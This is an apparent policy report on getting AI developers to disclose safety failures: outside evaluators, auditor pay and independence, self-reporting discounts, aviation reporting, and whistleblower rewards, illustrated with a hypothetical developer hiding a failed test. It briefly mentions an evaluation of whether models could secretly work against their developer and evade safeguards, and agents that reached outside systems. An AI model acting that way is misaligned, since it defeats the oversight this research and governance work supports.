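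METR is the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but can still publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

These terms were negotiated. As recently as 5 October, both developers were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only from evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The parties also discussed having the developer's staff watch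 the evaluators work. That might protect trade secrets, but few engineers would mention a missing test result in front of these observers.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms at length. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

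Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a contract can weaken staff interviews. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish anything it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. On these terms, if an engineer told the auditor about the twelfth set, the auditor could publish this only if the company confirmed it or she found the log. She would still know from the conversation which log to look for.

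As thezvi points out, the evaluators have much less access than an employee. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four projects includes checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Based on this description, the agreements should help find failures OpenAI has missed but offer little protection against those it has chosen to hide.

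Staff may also be nervous about talking to evaluators. Weeks before the agreements, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were really fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to working with outside assessors. An employee who doesn't know which account is right has good reason to tell evaluators as little as possible.

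### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In all these arrangements, the developer chose its evaluators. The best evidence on how much that matters comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where doubling government inspections did so little to reduce pollution. Gujarat also requires its most polluting plants to have a private audit every year. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

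*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative at 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting plants choose them. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks more closely earned more.

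The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their chimney smoke, while the researchers' own measurements put the true share at 59%. If every violation the auditors reported was genuine, they missed or hid nearly nine in ten of the plants that were over the limit. Their readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Many auditors worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. The reform therefore seems to have changed how auditors behaved, rather than just replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest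 cuts. An honest report carried the greatest risk for them, because the regulator kept its heaviest penalties for extreme polluters.

This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect both what they report and what companies do. However, the researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. Back-checks also require a measurement that a second person can repeat. An engineer can take another sample from a chimney, and a second evaluator can repeat Larch's twelve sets of tests, but two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether Larch has a good safety culture.

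Paying auditors centrally would be the easiest part to copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the whole industry could pay for audits, though they don't yet recommend a particular option. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, but Anthropic pays Faculty, which it named as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is a subsidiary of the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published a letter opposing commercial ties of this kind.

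An auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits in its OpenAI investigation and could hardly have managed without them. It also needed OpenAI to give it access, and will need the same from other developers in future investigations. METR acknowledged knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. A levy wouldn't solve this problem, but a legal right of entry would, because the auditor could then offend the company without losing access.

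### Paying auditors for what they catch

If a public fund paid the auditors, it would have to decide what to pay for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) argues that rewarding auditors for each failure they find can backfire.

In the model, AI companies race to bring a new system to market. A company that skips safety precautions goes faster but risks a disaster. Private regulators, licensed by the government, check the companies, and any company they catch being unsafe has to slow down. Each regulator first decides whether to spend money on good staff and tools. If it does, it may catch an unsafe company; otherwise, it can't. The companies see this choice before they decide how safe to be. Some are always safe, some never are, and some are safe only when their regulator has spent the money. Over time, companies and regulators copy whichever strategies have been most successful.

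Suppose that careful work costs a regulator $1 million more than careless work and catches 80% of unsafe companies, and that the government offers a $3 million bounty for each company caught. If companies were unsafe regardless, a careful regulator would gain (0.8 × 3) − 1, or $1.4 million on average. But if companies behave safely whenever they see that the regulator is careful, a careful regulator catches nobody and loses $1 million. The regulator does better by being careless, and the companies then stop being safe. The bounty therefore fails in the cases where careful regulation would have deterred unsafe behavior.

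Bova and colleagues prefer a "vigilant incentive", in which the government pays the $3 million unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. A careful regulator facing safe companies now earns $2 million, while a careless one facing unsafe companies earns nothing if the government always discovers its mistakes.

That last condition is hard to meet. If the government discovers only a share m of what careless regulators miss, those regulators keep 3 × (1 − m) million dollars on average, so careful work pays better only if m is more than a third. Raising the payment to $10 million would reduce the required share to a tenth, but Bova and colleagues warn that overly generous incentives can slow companies down when the risks are low. The government therefore needs its own way to find what auditors miss, such as Gujarat's back-checks. Employees who report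 a failure after a clean audit can also help, because their reports expose the auditor's mistake as well as the company's.

The model isn't based on data, and it assumes 50 private regulators and 50 companies learning from each other, far more than there are in frontier AI. It also leaves out regulators that find a failure and keep quiet to please a client, which was the main problem in Gujarat. The warning about bounties is still worth taking seriously, because an auditor who deters Larch from hiding anything will make few discoveries.

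### Objections to relying on outside evaluators

One objection is that there are too few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, and they accept that existing organisations could not meet demand if every developer wanted the highest level of audit.

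Six people can still make concealment riskier without reading everything, provided that they choose what to read and the company can't predict their choice. They could find Larch's twelfth set by comparing two records. Krell would rather have the team than not, and John Strand, who owns a security company, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight that people had been asking for. But a small team can't show that nothing is wrong, so it should publish what it didn't examine as well as what it did. Brundage and colleagues suggest enlarging the workforce by letting a lead auditor hire specialists from security, accounting and law firms for parts of the work.

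*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives worry that evaluators are too close to the companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to a researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that the board appointment came after the investigation. Others in the industry told Curi that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a developer are well qualified to evaluate its models.

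People who know where a developer might hide something have often worked for one, so expertise can conflict with independence. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company, and that recent employees work only on narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. Financial dependence may be harder to address than personal ties. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. There are few frontier developers, and an evaluator with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each.

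The evaluators also have no power to make a developer repair a model or delay a release. Henry Papadatos, who directs the evaluation group SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary steps are good but depend only on their goodwill. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do the checking while governments set and enforce minimum standards. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to assume the worst and say so in the report. That would help with a developer that cares about its reputation, but one close to beating its competitors might accept the bad publicity.

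The university researchers who tested the Volkswagens had no power over the company either. Their results led to an admission because regulators could refuse to let Volkswagen sell the next year's cars. AI evaluators would have similar influence if their findings went to an authority that could hold back a model. California is only beginning to consider this kind of oversight. According to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the state has passed laws on standards for evaluators and a public register of evaluators, and has asked experts whether to make embedding compulsory.

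## Do companies report their own failures when honesty is rewarded or required?

Outside evaluators spend much of their effort looking for problems that someone at the developer already knows about. Other industries have tried to get companies to report such problems themselves, by forgiving those that do or by making reporting mandatory.

### A discount for polluters who confess

In the 1990s, some American companies discovered that practices they had thought harmless were causing illegal emissions. They told the regulators, who might never have noticed, and received large fines. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) mentions the brewer Coors as one of these companies.

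The EPA responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy. The EPA divides a fine into a punitive part and a part that takes back whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. If a company finds a violation through regular self-checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it within 60, the EPA waives the whole punitive part. If the company finds the violation some other way, the EPA waives 75%. The company still has to hand over its gains.

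*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) lists nine conditions for the full discount. A company must report a violation before the EPA announces an inspection. The policy excludes repeats of recent violations, violations that caused serious harm or an imminent danger, and violations found through monitoring that the law already required.

The last two exclusions would be awkward for frontier AI. A regulator might require Larch to test its model in long conversations, so that the company couldn't avoid bad news. Under the EPA's terms, Larch would then get no discount for reporting the twelfth set, because the testing was required. A model that helps people break into industrial control systems might also count as too dangerous to qualify. An AI regulator could limit the exclusion for danger to harm that has already happened, so that the discount still covers dangerous failures that the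 developer can fix before they cause harm.

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the EPA's Audit Policy between 1997 and 2003 (Toffel and Short 2008, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*). The EPA cited totals like this as a success, but Pfaff and Sanchirico found that companies mostly disclosed failures to report or keep records. These made up 91.5% of the roughly 3,400 violations in 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, but only 17% of the violations the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. In one newsletter the EPA highlighted 600 disclosed violations, of which 511 came from a single telephone company that hadn't notified the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

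Failing to report a large store of poison can be more serious than a small leak, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines the EPA would have charged before any discount. These were lower for disclosed violations, which supports the view that companies mostly disclosed minor ones.

The design of the discount may explain part of this, because the EPA waives the entire punitive fine but still collects what the company saved by breaking the rule. In 2005 the EPA inspected or evaluated about 21,000 of the 1.1 million facilities it regulated, or 1.9%. If a facility with that chance of inspection would pay $100,000 when caught, hiding a violation costs it about $1,900 a year on average. A company that saved $200 by filing a form late would then do better to report itself and pay the $200, while one that saved $20,000 by putting off new equipment would do better to keep quiet. This example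 is only illustrative, since state agencies also inspect and large plants get far more visits than small ones.

Companies may also disclose small violations to distract the regulator from large ones. Larch could report two trivial logging errors and gain a reputation for candour while omitting the twelfth set. A regulator that judged developers by how many failures they reported would be easy to fool this way.

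### What prompts a company to disclose

Companies are more likely to report their own violations when the regulator is already scrutinizing them. *Turning Themselves In*, a working paper that led to a 2008 article by Short and Toffel, found that facilities disclosed violations more often if the EPA had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Larger facilities also disclosed more. Stafford found that facilities handling hazardous waste were likewise more likely to disclose violations if they were inspected frequently.

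This could be because inspections make companies afraid of being caught, or because facilities with many problems attract more inspectors and also have more to disclose. *Turning Themselves In* found that facilities disclosed more when the EPA had narrowly targeted them through a special initiative. The second explanation accounts for this result less easily, because in some of these initiatives the EPA asks everyone in an industry or region to check for one kind of violation and report it, so a facility can be targeted without having a bad record.

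However, one study found no sign that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that had broken environmental law without using it. The second group's violations had all been discovered, so enforcement had already reached those companies, which makes the comparison a poor test of whether enforcement encourages others to disclose. On balance, the evidence favours a link between enforcement and disclosure but doesn't establish how strong it is.

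Some states went further than the EPA and offered companies legal immunity for violations they disclosed, or a privilege that keeps internal audit documents out of court. *Turning Themselves In* found some evidence that immunity encouraged disclosure and none that the privilege did. AI developers may ask for a similar privilege as a condition of looking for their own failures. It would make concealment harder to prove later, and it does not seem to encourage much disclosure.

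A targeted initiative would be easier to copy. After the attack on Hugging Face, a regulator could have asked every frontier developer to search its test records for agents that had reached outside systems. It could also have offered lenient terms for anything reported within a month. Anthropic found its first three incidents through a search like this.

### Do companies that confess become cleaner?

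Toffel and Short tested whether companies that disclosed violations went on to pollute less. They looked at accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, which better maintenance and regular self-checks should prevent. Their working paper used a matched sample of 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed a violation. They compared facilities in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years.

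After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases than the matched facilities, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Almost all of the benefit came from facilities with clean records, whose releases fell by 23%. Releases at facilities with recent violations fell by 7%, which could easily be chance. The final article, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), also reports that disclosers improved their compliance and environmental performance.

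Facilities choose whether to disclose violations, which makes it hard to isolate the policy's effect. A new plant manager who cares about safety might both repair the tanks and disclose an old violation, in which case the plant would have become cleaner without the policy. Matching on past inspections can't rule this out, because the EPA's records don't show managers' intentions. The figures for accidental releases also come from the facilities' own reports. Among 178 chemical plants, those that used the policy later had about the same emissions as those that didn't.

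A regulator deciding where to send inspectors may not need to know whether disclosure caused the improvement. If facilities with clean records tend to improve after they disclose, the regulator can safely inspect them less. The working paper found that disclosers received 17% fewer inspections, and that the reduction went to facilities with clean records. Stafford also found fewer inspections after disclosure, but in her hazardous-waste data, facilities with poor records benefited more.

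So the EPA doesn't seem to have inspected companies more, on average, because they disclosed violations, although companies might not have known this in advance. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a red flag. One inspector said that a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. Larch would want a written promise that disclosing a failure wouldn't lead to extra inspections before it relied on the average.

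### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System the following year so that such warnings would be shared. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA's staff remove identifying details before sharing what they learn. The FAA has promised not to use the reports against those who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

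Pilots also get some protection if the FAA learns of a mistake from someone else. It can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she sent NASA a report within ten days. The mistake must have been unintentional, must not have involved an accident, a crime or a lack of competence, and must be her first recorded violation in five years. Pilots often can't tell whether an air traffic controller noticed an error, so they have reason to make the small effort of filing a report.

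Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program. Employees report to the airline, and a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union decides what to do. It normally chooses training or another remedy instead of punishment. The programmes exclude crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety.

These programmes clearly persuade people to report, since NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year. It is harder to tell whether they have made flying safer. In 2004 the US government's audit office, quoted by Toffel and Short, noted that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring the reporting system's overall effect. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and cockpit warning systems have also improved. Researchers also can't tell from NASA's reports how common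 a mistake is, because nobody knows how many pilots stay silent.

A similar channel for AI would suit the two Larch engineers who ran the twelfth set and told nobody. They could send the result to a body that can't punish them and that would warn other developers. The channel would help much less with a vice-president who strikes the result from a report, because aviation's protections exclude deliberate misconduct. It would also protect only individuals, so Larch would still bear the full cost of delay and repair.

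The FAA has a separate programme that lets airlines avoid fines by disclosing their own violations. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines truthfully told the FAA that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. The programme required the airline to have stopped the violation, but the FAA accepted the report without checking that the danger was over. Southwest kept flying the planes for another week or so, making nearly 1,500 more flights, and an FAA supervisor let it. Southwest later found cracks in six of the planes. The case became public after two FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress, and the airline eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

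### Injuries that never reach the log

Most American employers have to keep a log of work injuries. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, inspects the logs, and the government uses a sample of them to estimate the national injury rate. Researchers can find injuries missing from the logs by comparing them with other lists, such as insurance claims and hospital records. They can then use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many injuries appear on none of them.

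Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the national survey missed up to 68% of work-related injuries and illnesses in Michigan. Employers hiding injuries does not explain the whole gap, since some illnesses take years to appear and a sore back may become a serious injury only after the employer has completed the log. A 2008 study by Tahira Probst and colleagues came closer to measuring how much employers themselves leave out, by comparing the logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from the same site. Contractors with a poor safety climate left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, while those with a good one left out 47%.

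Bonuses for low injury counts are one likely cause. Suppose each member of a crew of 20 gets $500 for a month without an injury. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $500 and costs her colleagues another $9,500. A manager whose bonus depends on the count has little reason to ask about the wrist. When Glenn Pransky and colleagues surveyed 98 industrial workers in 1999, fewer than 5% had officially reported an injury or illness in the past year, although 30% said they had lost work time or had their duties restricted because of one. Workers said they feared reprisals, and the researchers found that managers' wish to reach zero reported injuries had created barriers to reporting. But in 2012 the government's audit office found little research on how much bonuses reduce reporting, so the effect is plausible but not well measured.

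Fear of inspection can also lead companies to report fewer failures. In 1981, OSHA began checking a factory's injury log first and ending the inspection there if the injury rate was below the manufacturing average. Employers kept these logs themselves, so they could avoid a full inspection by leaving injuries out. Two economists, John Ruser and Robert Smith, later found some evidence that employers responded to the policy by recording fewer injuries. An AI regulator would create the same incentive to underreport if it audited the developers that reported the most incidents.

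### How much leniency depends on detection

Economists expect lower penalties for confessing to attract only those who think they might otherwise be caught. Disclosures under the Audit Policy mostly fit this view, since they tended to follow inspections and seldom concerned the costliest violations. Aviation seems to contradict it, because pilots report many mistakes that nobody else would have found.

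The difference probably comes from how much time or money reporting takes. A pilot spends perhaps half an hour on a form. If a suspension would cost her $10,000 and she thinks there is a 2% chance that someone noticed her mistake, the report is worth about $200 to her. Reporting the twelfth set would cost Larch $50 million even if the regulator charged no penalty. Leniency can therefore work with little detection when reporting is easy, but it won't persuade a developer to report an expensive failure unless the developer also fears being caught.

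Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, argues that a discount has little effect on companies that break the rules on purpose. To earn it, they have to repair the violation, which usually costs about as much as obeying the rule, so a company willing to pay for the repair would already have complied. Larch didn't intend its model to fail in long conversations, so a discount might persuade it to report. A discount would do little to persuade a developer that had knowingly launched without a promised safeguard, unless audits became more frequent or fines larger.

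### When the company decides what counts

Mandatory reporting doesn't depend on the developer finding honesty worthwhile. It also removes OpenAI's excuse over the German wiki, that there was no clear reporting standard. Failing to report by the deadline becomes an offence, which an auditor can check for and an employee can report.

But the company is usually the first to decide whether an event counts as an incident. Under OSHA's rules, a cut that needs stitches goes in the injury log, while one that a nurse closes with adhesive strips normally counts as first aid and doesn't. Although this rule is precise, some employers changed the treatment to avoid recording injuries. In a 2009 survey by the government's audit office, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said they had been pressured to undertreat workers so that an injury would stay off the log.

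Some employers fail to report even unmistakable events. Since 2015, American employers have had to tell OSHA within 24 hours when a work injury leads to a hospital admission or the loss of a limb, finger or eye. OSHA received 10,388 such reports in the first year but thought that perhaps half or more of severe injuries went unreported, partly because state insurance claims suggested a higher total. Some employers may not have known about the rule. OSHA still learned from the reports about dangerous workplaces it might never have visited.

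AI incidents are harder to define than amputations. If a law covered only actual harm, Larch could leave out the twelfth set because nobody had yet carried out an attack. If it covered "serious" risks, the vice-president could decide that a weakness found only in long conversations wasn't serious. Kolt and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harms from systems already in use. Their proposed scheme is broader, and developers would have to contribute safety information to receive it from others. This gives developers a reason to take part, but Larch could qualify by sharing only minor problems, like the unreported batteries at GTE, the telephone company with 511 violations.

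Rules tied to observable events would leave less room for judgement. A regulator could require a report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, someone disables a safeguard, or a test result exceeds a limit the developer has published. The twelfth set would have to be reported under the last rule, since 15.5% is well above the promised 2%. Developers would then have a reason to publish vaguer limits, so the regulator would need to set some of its own.

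The developer could also keep a list of every event it considered and decided not to report, and let an auditor sample it. Suppose that Larch logs 400 events and reports eight. If 20 of the other 392 should have been reported, an auditor who checks 50 at random has about a 94% chance of finding at least one. If Larch has misclassified only the twelfth set, her chance is about 13%. Sampling is much more likely to expose a habit of playing down incidents than to find a single hidden one. If the vice-president keeps the twelfth set off the list, sampling can't find it, and the regulator has to rely on the test logs or on one of the three other people who know.

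## Do rewards bring out information that employees would otherwise keep to themselves?

When twenty people at Larch knew about a failure and each had a 2% chance of reporting it, a $107 million penalty was enough to make disclosure pay. Only three people besides the vice-president know about the twelfth set, so each would need about a 13% chance of reporting for the same audit and penalty to be enough. Reward schemes are meant to produce increases like this.

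### How the schemes pay

The SEC, the US financial regulator, runs the best-known scheme. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects if they volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. It normally starts from 30% if an award of that size is unlikely to exceed $5 million. It pays nothing until it has collected money. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower identified key witnesses and saved the staff a lot of time, but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected any.

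The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the federal government. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis explains how this works. The whistleblower hires her own lawyer and files the lawsuit in secret, which gives the Justice Department time to investigate before the company finds out. If the department joins the case, she receives 15% to 25% of what the government recovers. If it doesn't, she can continue alone and receive 25% to 30%. The government can recover up to three times its loss, so a $10 million fraud could bring in $30 million. A whistleblower with the department's support would then get $4.5 million to $7.5 million, and her lawyer would usually take about 30% of that.

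A 2015 law created a similar scheme for car safety. Employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers can report a serious defect, or a company's failure to tell the regulator about one. Whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects if the penalties exceed $1 million.

On 20 October 2026 the Justice Department announced a scheme that pays much less but much sooner. Whistleblowers can receive $10,000 to $30,000 when prosecutors bring charges, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026). The scheme covers fraud in health care and in certain federal benefit programmes, and generally excludes people who took a meaningful part in the crime. Someone whose tip later leads to a large penalty can still claim a bigger award from another programme. The Treasury has committed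 $25 million, enough for at least 833 awards if all of it went to whistleblowers.

Whether any of these payments would persuade an employee depends on what she stands to lose. Let C be the cost of reporting to her, M the value she places on doing the right thing, F the penalty, s her share of it, and p the chance that her report leads the authority to collect it. She reports if

p × s × F + M > C

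Suppose that reporting would cost one of Larch's engineers $3 million in lost earnings, and that she would give up $1 million to see the model repaired. She will report only if her expected reward is more than $2 million. If she would get 20% of a $120 million penalty, she will report as long as p is above about 8%. If the law capped the penalty at $5 million, her share would be at most $1 million, and she would keep quiet even if she were certain of success. A $30,000 payment would change the decision only for someone who was already close to reporting.

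### Tips and awards in 2026

In the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The table compares these figures with those for the three previous years.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | $600 million | 784 |
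| 2024 | 25,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | $158 million | 348 |

These totals are weak evidence on whether money persuades people to report. From 2023 to 2025, the amount awarded fell by 90% while the number of tips rose by half. However, a single award of $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 total, and awards usually come years after the tip.

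The number of tips is even harder to interpret. Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips in 2025 and more than 14,000 the year before. Tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, from about 11,000 to about 15,000, but the official total rose by only 8% because those two people sent fewer. Jarvis (2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers now attribute a surge of tips to AI, which may make future totals even less informative.

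Most people who claim an award get nothing. In 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and issued final denials to 275. The average award was about $5.4 million in 2024, $1.3 million in 2025 and $2.4 million in 2026. Smoak, writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the SEC has become stingier but still strongly supports the programme (*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026).

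The decline in enforcement could reduce future awards further. The SEC brought fewer than half as many cases in 2026 as in 2023, and ordered companies and individuals to pay about $860 million, not counting amounts that parallel cases had already covered. Even if whistleblowers had prompted all of these cases and the SEC had collected every dollar, a 30% share would come to only about $258 million. A reward scheme for AI would depend just as much on a regulator willing to bring cases and impose large penalties.

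Lawsuits under the False Claims Act involve more money. In the 2018 fiscal year, those filed by whistleblowers recovered $2.1 billion for the government and earned the whistleblowers $301 million, according to Leder-Luis. Whistleblowers filed 979 lawsuits in the 2024 fiscal year, a record at the time.

### Who brings fraud to light?

Comparing industries where rewards are common with industries where they are rare is a better test of whether money matters. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and excluded those against smaller or foreign companies, those that courts had dismissed, and those that had settled for less than $3 million. After some further checks, 216 cases remained. They then read about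 800 news articles on each case to identify who had first exposed the problem.

Employees revealed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). The media and regulators outside finance revealed 13% each. The true share for employees could be higher, because some journalists may have had secret help from employees.

In health care, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in all other industries. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees who discover overbilling can often sue under the False Claims Act. Those in the sample who sued successfully received an average of $46.7 million.

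This is good evidence that rewards bring out information, but it has three weaknesses. The percentages imply that health care supplied only about a tenth of the frauds, perhaps two dozen cases. Employees' share of the discoveries can also rise without more employees speaking up. If employees reveal 14 frauds in each of two industries, and everyone else reveals 86 in the first but only 20 in the second, the employees' shares are 14% and 41%. Finally, the study can't include frauds that nobody revealed, which are the ones a reward would need to bring out.

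Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that a 2002 law protecting corporate whistleblowers from retaliation had any effect. This is weak evidence that money works and protection doesn't, because the data ended in 2004, which gave employees little time to learn about the law or trust it. Over the same period, the share of frauds that auditors revealed rose from 6% to 24%, which would have reduced the employees' share even if just as many employees had spoken up.

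### The claim that whistleblowers reveal 40% of fraud

In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Ganz and Koch (2026) claim that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncover 16.5%. The 40% figure is more than twice the share that Dyck and colleagues attributed to employees.

The guide cites a 2018 law review article by Sonia Katyal. The numbers closely match those in a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, in which tips uncovered 39.1% of cases and internal audits 16.5%. But only about half of the tips came from employees. Many others came from customers and suppliers, and some were anonymous. Employees' tips therefore uncovered about a fifth of the cases, close to the 17% in the study by Dyck and colleagues.

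The survey also covered a different kind of wrongdoing, in which people cheated the organisation they worked for, for example by stealing from it or taking bribes. The employer is the victim and usually wants to know, so an employee can report a colleague to a manager or a company hotline. Few of the organisations offered rewards, so the 40% figure is evidence that tips are useful, but not that paying for them works. It is a particularly poor guide to what would happen at Larch, where a member of senior management is hiding the problem.

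### Do rewards deter wrongdoing?

A reward scheme might produce many tips without deterring anyone. It might also deter wrongdoing while making the official record look worse. Suppose companies commit 100 frauds a year and the authorities find 20. A reward scheme then cuts the number of frauds to 80 and doubles the detection rate to 40%, so the authorities find 32. Known fraud has risen by 60%, although actual fraud has fallen by 20%. To measure deterrence, researchers need an estimate of fraud that doesn't depend on somebody reporting it.

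The SEC's scheme applied to every listed American company at almost the same time, which left no obvious comparison group. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) partly solves this problem by using older state laws. Some states already paid people who exposed fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested. The SEC's scheme, which took effect in 2011, should have made less difference to these companies, so if rewards deter fraud, fraud should have fallen more at the others.

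An earlier dissertation by Lee found that exposure to a state law reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. After the SEC's scheme began, the probability fell more at companies that had not been exposed to a state law.

The result depends on how the researchers measured undiscovered fraud. Berger and Lee used a score based on a company's published accounts, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. A high score means the accounts have features associated with misstatements, such as unusual differences between reported profits and cash received. A fall in the score could mean that companies committed less fraud, or that they avoided accounting that looks suspicious. Honest companies might also have become more cautious, which would lower their scores without preventing any fraud.

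Accounting fraud resembles the omission at Larch because in both cases a company misleads outsiders about something it knows. But if rewards reduced concealment at AI developers by the same 7%, developers would still hide 93 of every 100 failures they would have hidden without rewards.

Employees who speak up may also deter misconduct even when nobody pays them to. In a 2017 study, Jaron Wilde examined companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation after raising concerns about financial misconduct. Afterwards, these companies misreported their finances less than similar companies and became less aggressive in avoiding tax. The effect lasted at least two years. The study supports encouraging employees to report. It doesn't test whether rewards would encourage them, because OSHA can order compensation for retaliation but doesn't offer a share of a fine.

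### What lawsuits saved Medicare

The largest estimate of deterrence comes from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Leder-Luis studied dozens of whistleblower lawsuits against hundreds of defendants, in four groups based on the type of fraud alleged.

For each group, Leder-Luis compared Medicare's spending on the treatments in question with its spending on a weighted mix of similar treatments that no lawsuit had challenged. The mix followed the same trend before the lawsuits, so it gave an estimate of what Medicare would have spent without them. Leder-Luis also subtracted any extra spending on substitutes from the savings. Otherwise, a hospital that switched from one unnecessary treatment to another would have appeared to save Medicare money.

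Medicare saved an estimated $18.9 billion in the first five years after the lawsuits began. That is about $10 for every dollar of the $1.9 billion in settlements, although the ratio varied widely between the four groups. Running the whole system cost the federal government less than $108.5 million in 2018.

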